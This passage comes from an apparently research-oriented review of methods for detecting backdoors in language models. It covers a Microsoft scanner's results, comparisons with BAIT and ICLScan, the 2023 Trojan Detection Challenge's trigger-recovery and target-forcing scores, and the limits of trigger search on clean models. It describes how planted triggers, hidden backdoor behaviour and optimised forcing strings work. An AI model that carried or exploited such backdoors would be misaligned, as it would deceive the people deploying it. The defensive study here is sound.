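The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. The first is based on attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens draw little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. A candidate also scores higher if it makes the next tokens more predictable or the model's usual response unlikely.

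This search does not depend on the number of possible targets or the vocabulary size, and it needs only forward passes. The crucial assumption is that the trigger appears often enough in the outputs for the second step to find it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these (88 percent) and flagged no clean models, though with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 25 percent. In the other six backdoored models, the trigger made the model write code with security flaws. The scanner detected five of these. For one of the five, it found a phrase that was unlike the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

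The scanner does not need the target as input, but the user must have some idea of what its last step should measure. For the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how similar the responses became, and for the code, it used a program that checks for known security flaws. A backdoor that subtly changes medical advice, for example, would require another measure.

The researchers also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a method from 2025 that tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The figures are shares of backdoored models detected:

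| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT ran out of time on the smallest model. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma models have large vocabularies, so even one with few parameters can be slow to inspect. But Shen and colleagues took little more than an hour to inspect a far larger Gemma model, so the two groups must have used different settings or hardware. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the real target. It then needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious and to stop the search early.

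The gap between BAIT and the Microsoft scanner is small on the larger models. BAIT's rates don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 but would fit groups of 7 and 13, so the comparison may not use exactly the same models. ICLScan did much worse, and it detected these backdoors only when the researchers told it the exact target. As in many earlier comparisons, the team that developed the winning method ran the test.

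A separate experiment casts doubt on how widely the memorisation assumption holds. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger is a theme, an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The experiment did not use the Microsoft scanner's full range of sampling settings, but the scanner's second step needs strings that recur across many outputs, so one related output in 512 would not be enough. The scanner may therefore work best on fixed phrases that the model saw repeatedly during training.

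### Forcing the target is easier than recovering the trigger

The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether entrants could reconstruct triggers given the target texts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and its results. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to predict the triggers for the other 80. Their methods could use at most two days of computation on an A100 processor.

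The score was the average of two measures, both based on BLEU. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate recall, the organisers compared each planted trigger with the most similar one that the entrant submitted. If Y is the set of planted triggers for a target and X the set of submitted ones, then

recall = average over y in Y of the highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X.

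The other measure was the reverse-engineered attack success rate, which here means success in forcing the target text. The organisers gave the model each submitted trigger and compared its output with the target:

forcing = average of BLEU(output, target).

A submission could force every target perfectly without containing any of the planted triggers. The results for the smaller model came close to this:

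| Method | Recall | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Greedy coordinate gradient uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, tests a random selection of them and keeps the one that helps most. The winning team's version elicited the target outputs almost perfectly, but its recall of 0.167 was hardly better than chance. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the example triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because unrelated sentences share some words. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the baseline at about 0.14.

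The winning team averaged 0.577 by almost completely solving one part of the problem, forcing, while making little or no progress on the other. The average alone could give the impression that the method had solved over half the problem. Most other entrants also came close to 100 percent on forcing, some with simple evolutionary search.

The planted triggers were hard to recover because they did not stand out from other strings that forced the same targets. When Maloyan and colleagues started searches from planted triggers in the development models, the optimiser easily found better strings nearby, so even a good optimiser would not necessarily arrive at the planted trigger. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models but only partly succeeded.

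The recall here contrasts sharply with that of *CSO-LLM*, whose greedy search recovered 94 percent of the tokens in "Tell me seriously". But that search looked for one short English phrase in each model, with a penalty that steered it away from misleading words, whereas the challenge models each contained 1,000 triggers. The measures also differ, since *CSO-LLM* counts individual tokens while BLEU also rewards longer matching sequences. The results are therefore compatible, and recovering a trigger may be feasible for a single short phrase in a classifier but not for many varied triggers in a model that writes free text.

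A defender who only has to decide whether to use a model may not need a backdoor's exact trigger, because an approximate one can also reveal the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in Llama-3.1-8B three or more tokens usually did. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate planted backdoors.

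More seriously, the string may have nothing to do with tampering. Optimised text can also exploit ordinary weaknesses in a clean model, just as a large enough patch can change the output of a clean image classifier. Finding a working trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that such triggers are harder to find in clean models. Suppose a search finds one in 99 percent of backdoored models and 90 percent of clean ones. If a model had a 50 percent chance of being backdoored before the search, finding a trigger would raise that to only about 52 percent.

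The 2023 challenge could not measure this difference because it had no clean models and every entrant knew the targets. A test of detection would run the same search, with the same limits on length and computation, on clean models of the same kind. It would also check whether each string works on many prompts, since a planted trigger usually has to.

Repairing the model requires more than finding a substitute string, because training the model to ignore that string may leave the planted trigger working. The repair therefore has to be tested on triggers that the search did not produce. Benchmark evaluators can do this easily because they know the planted trigger, but a defender who has downloaded a suspicious model does not know it.
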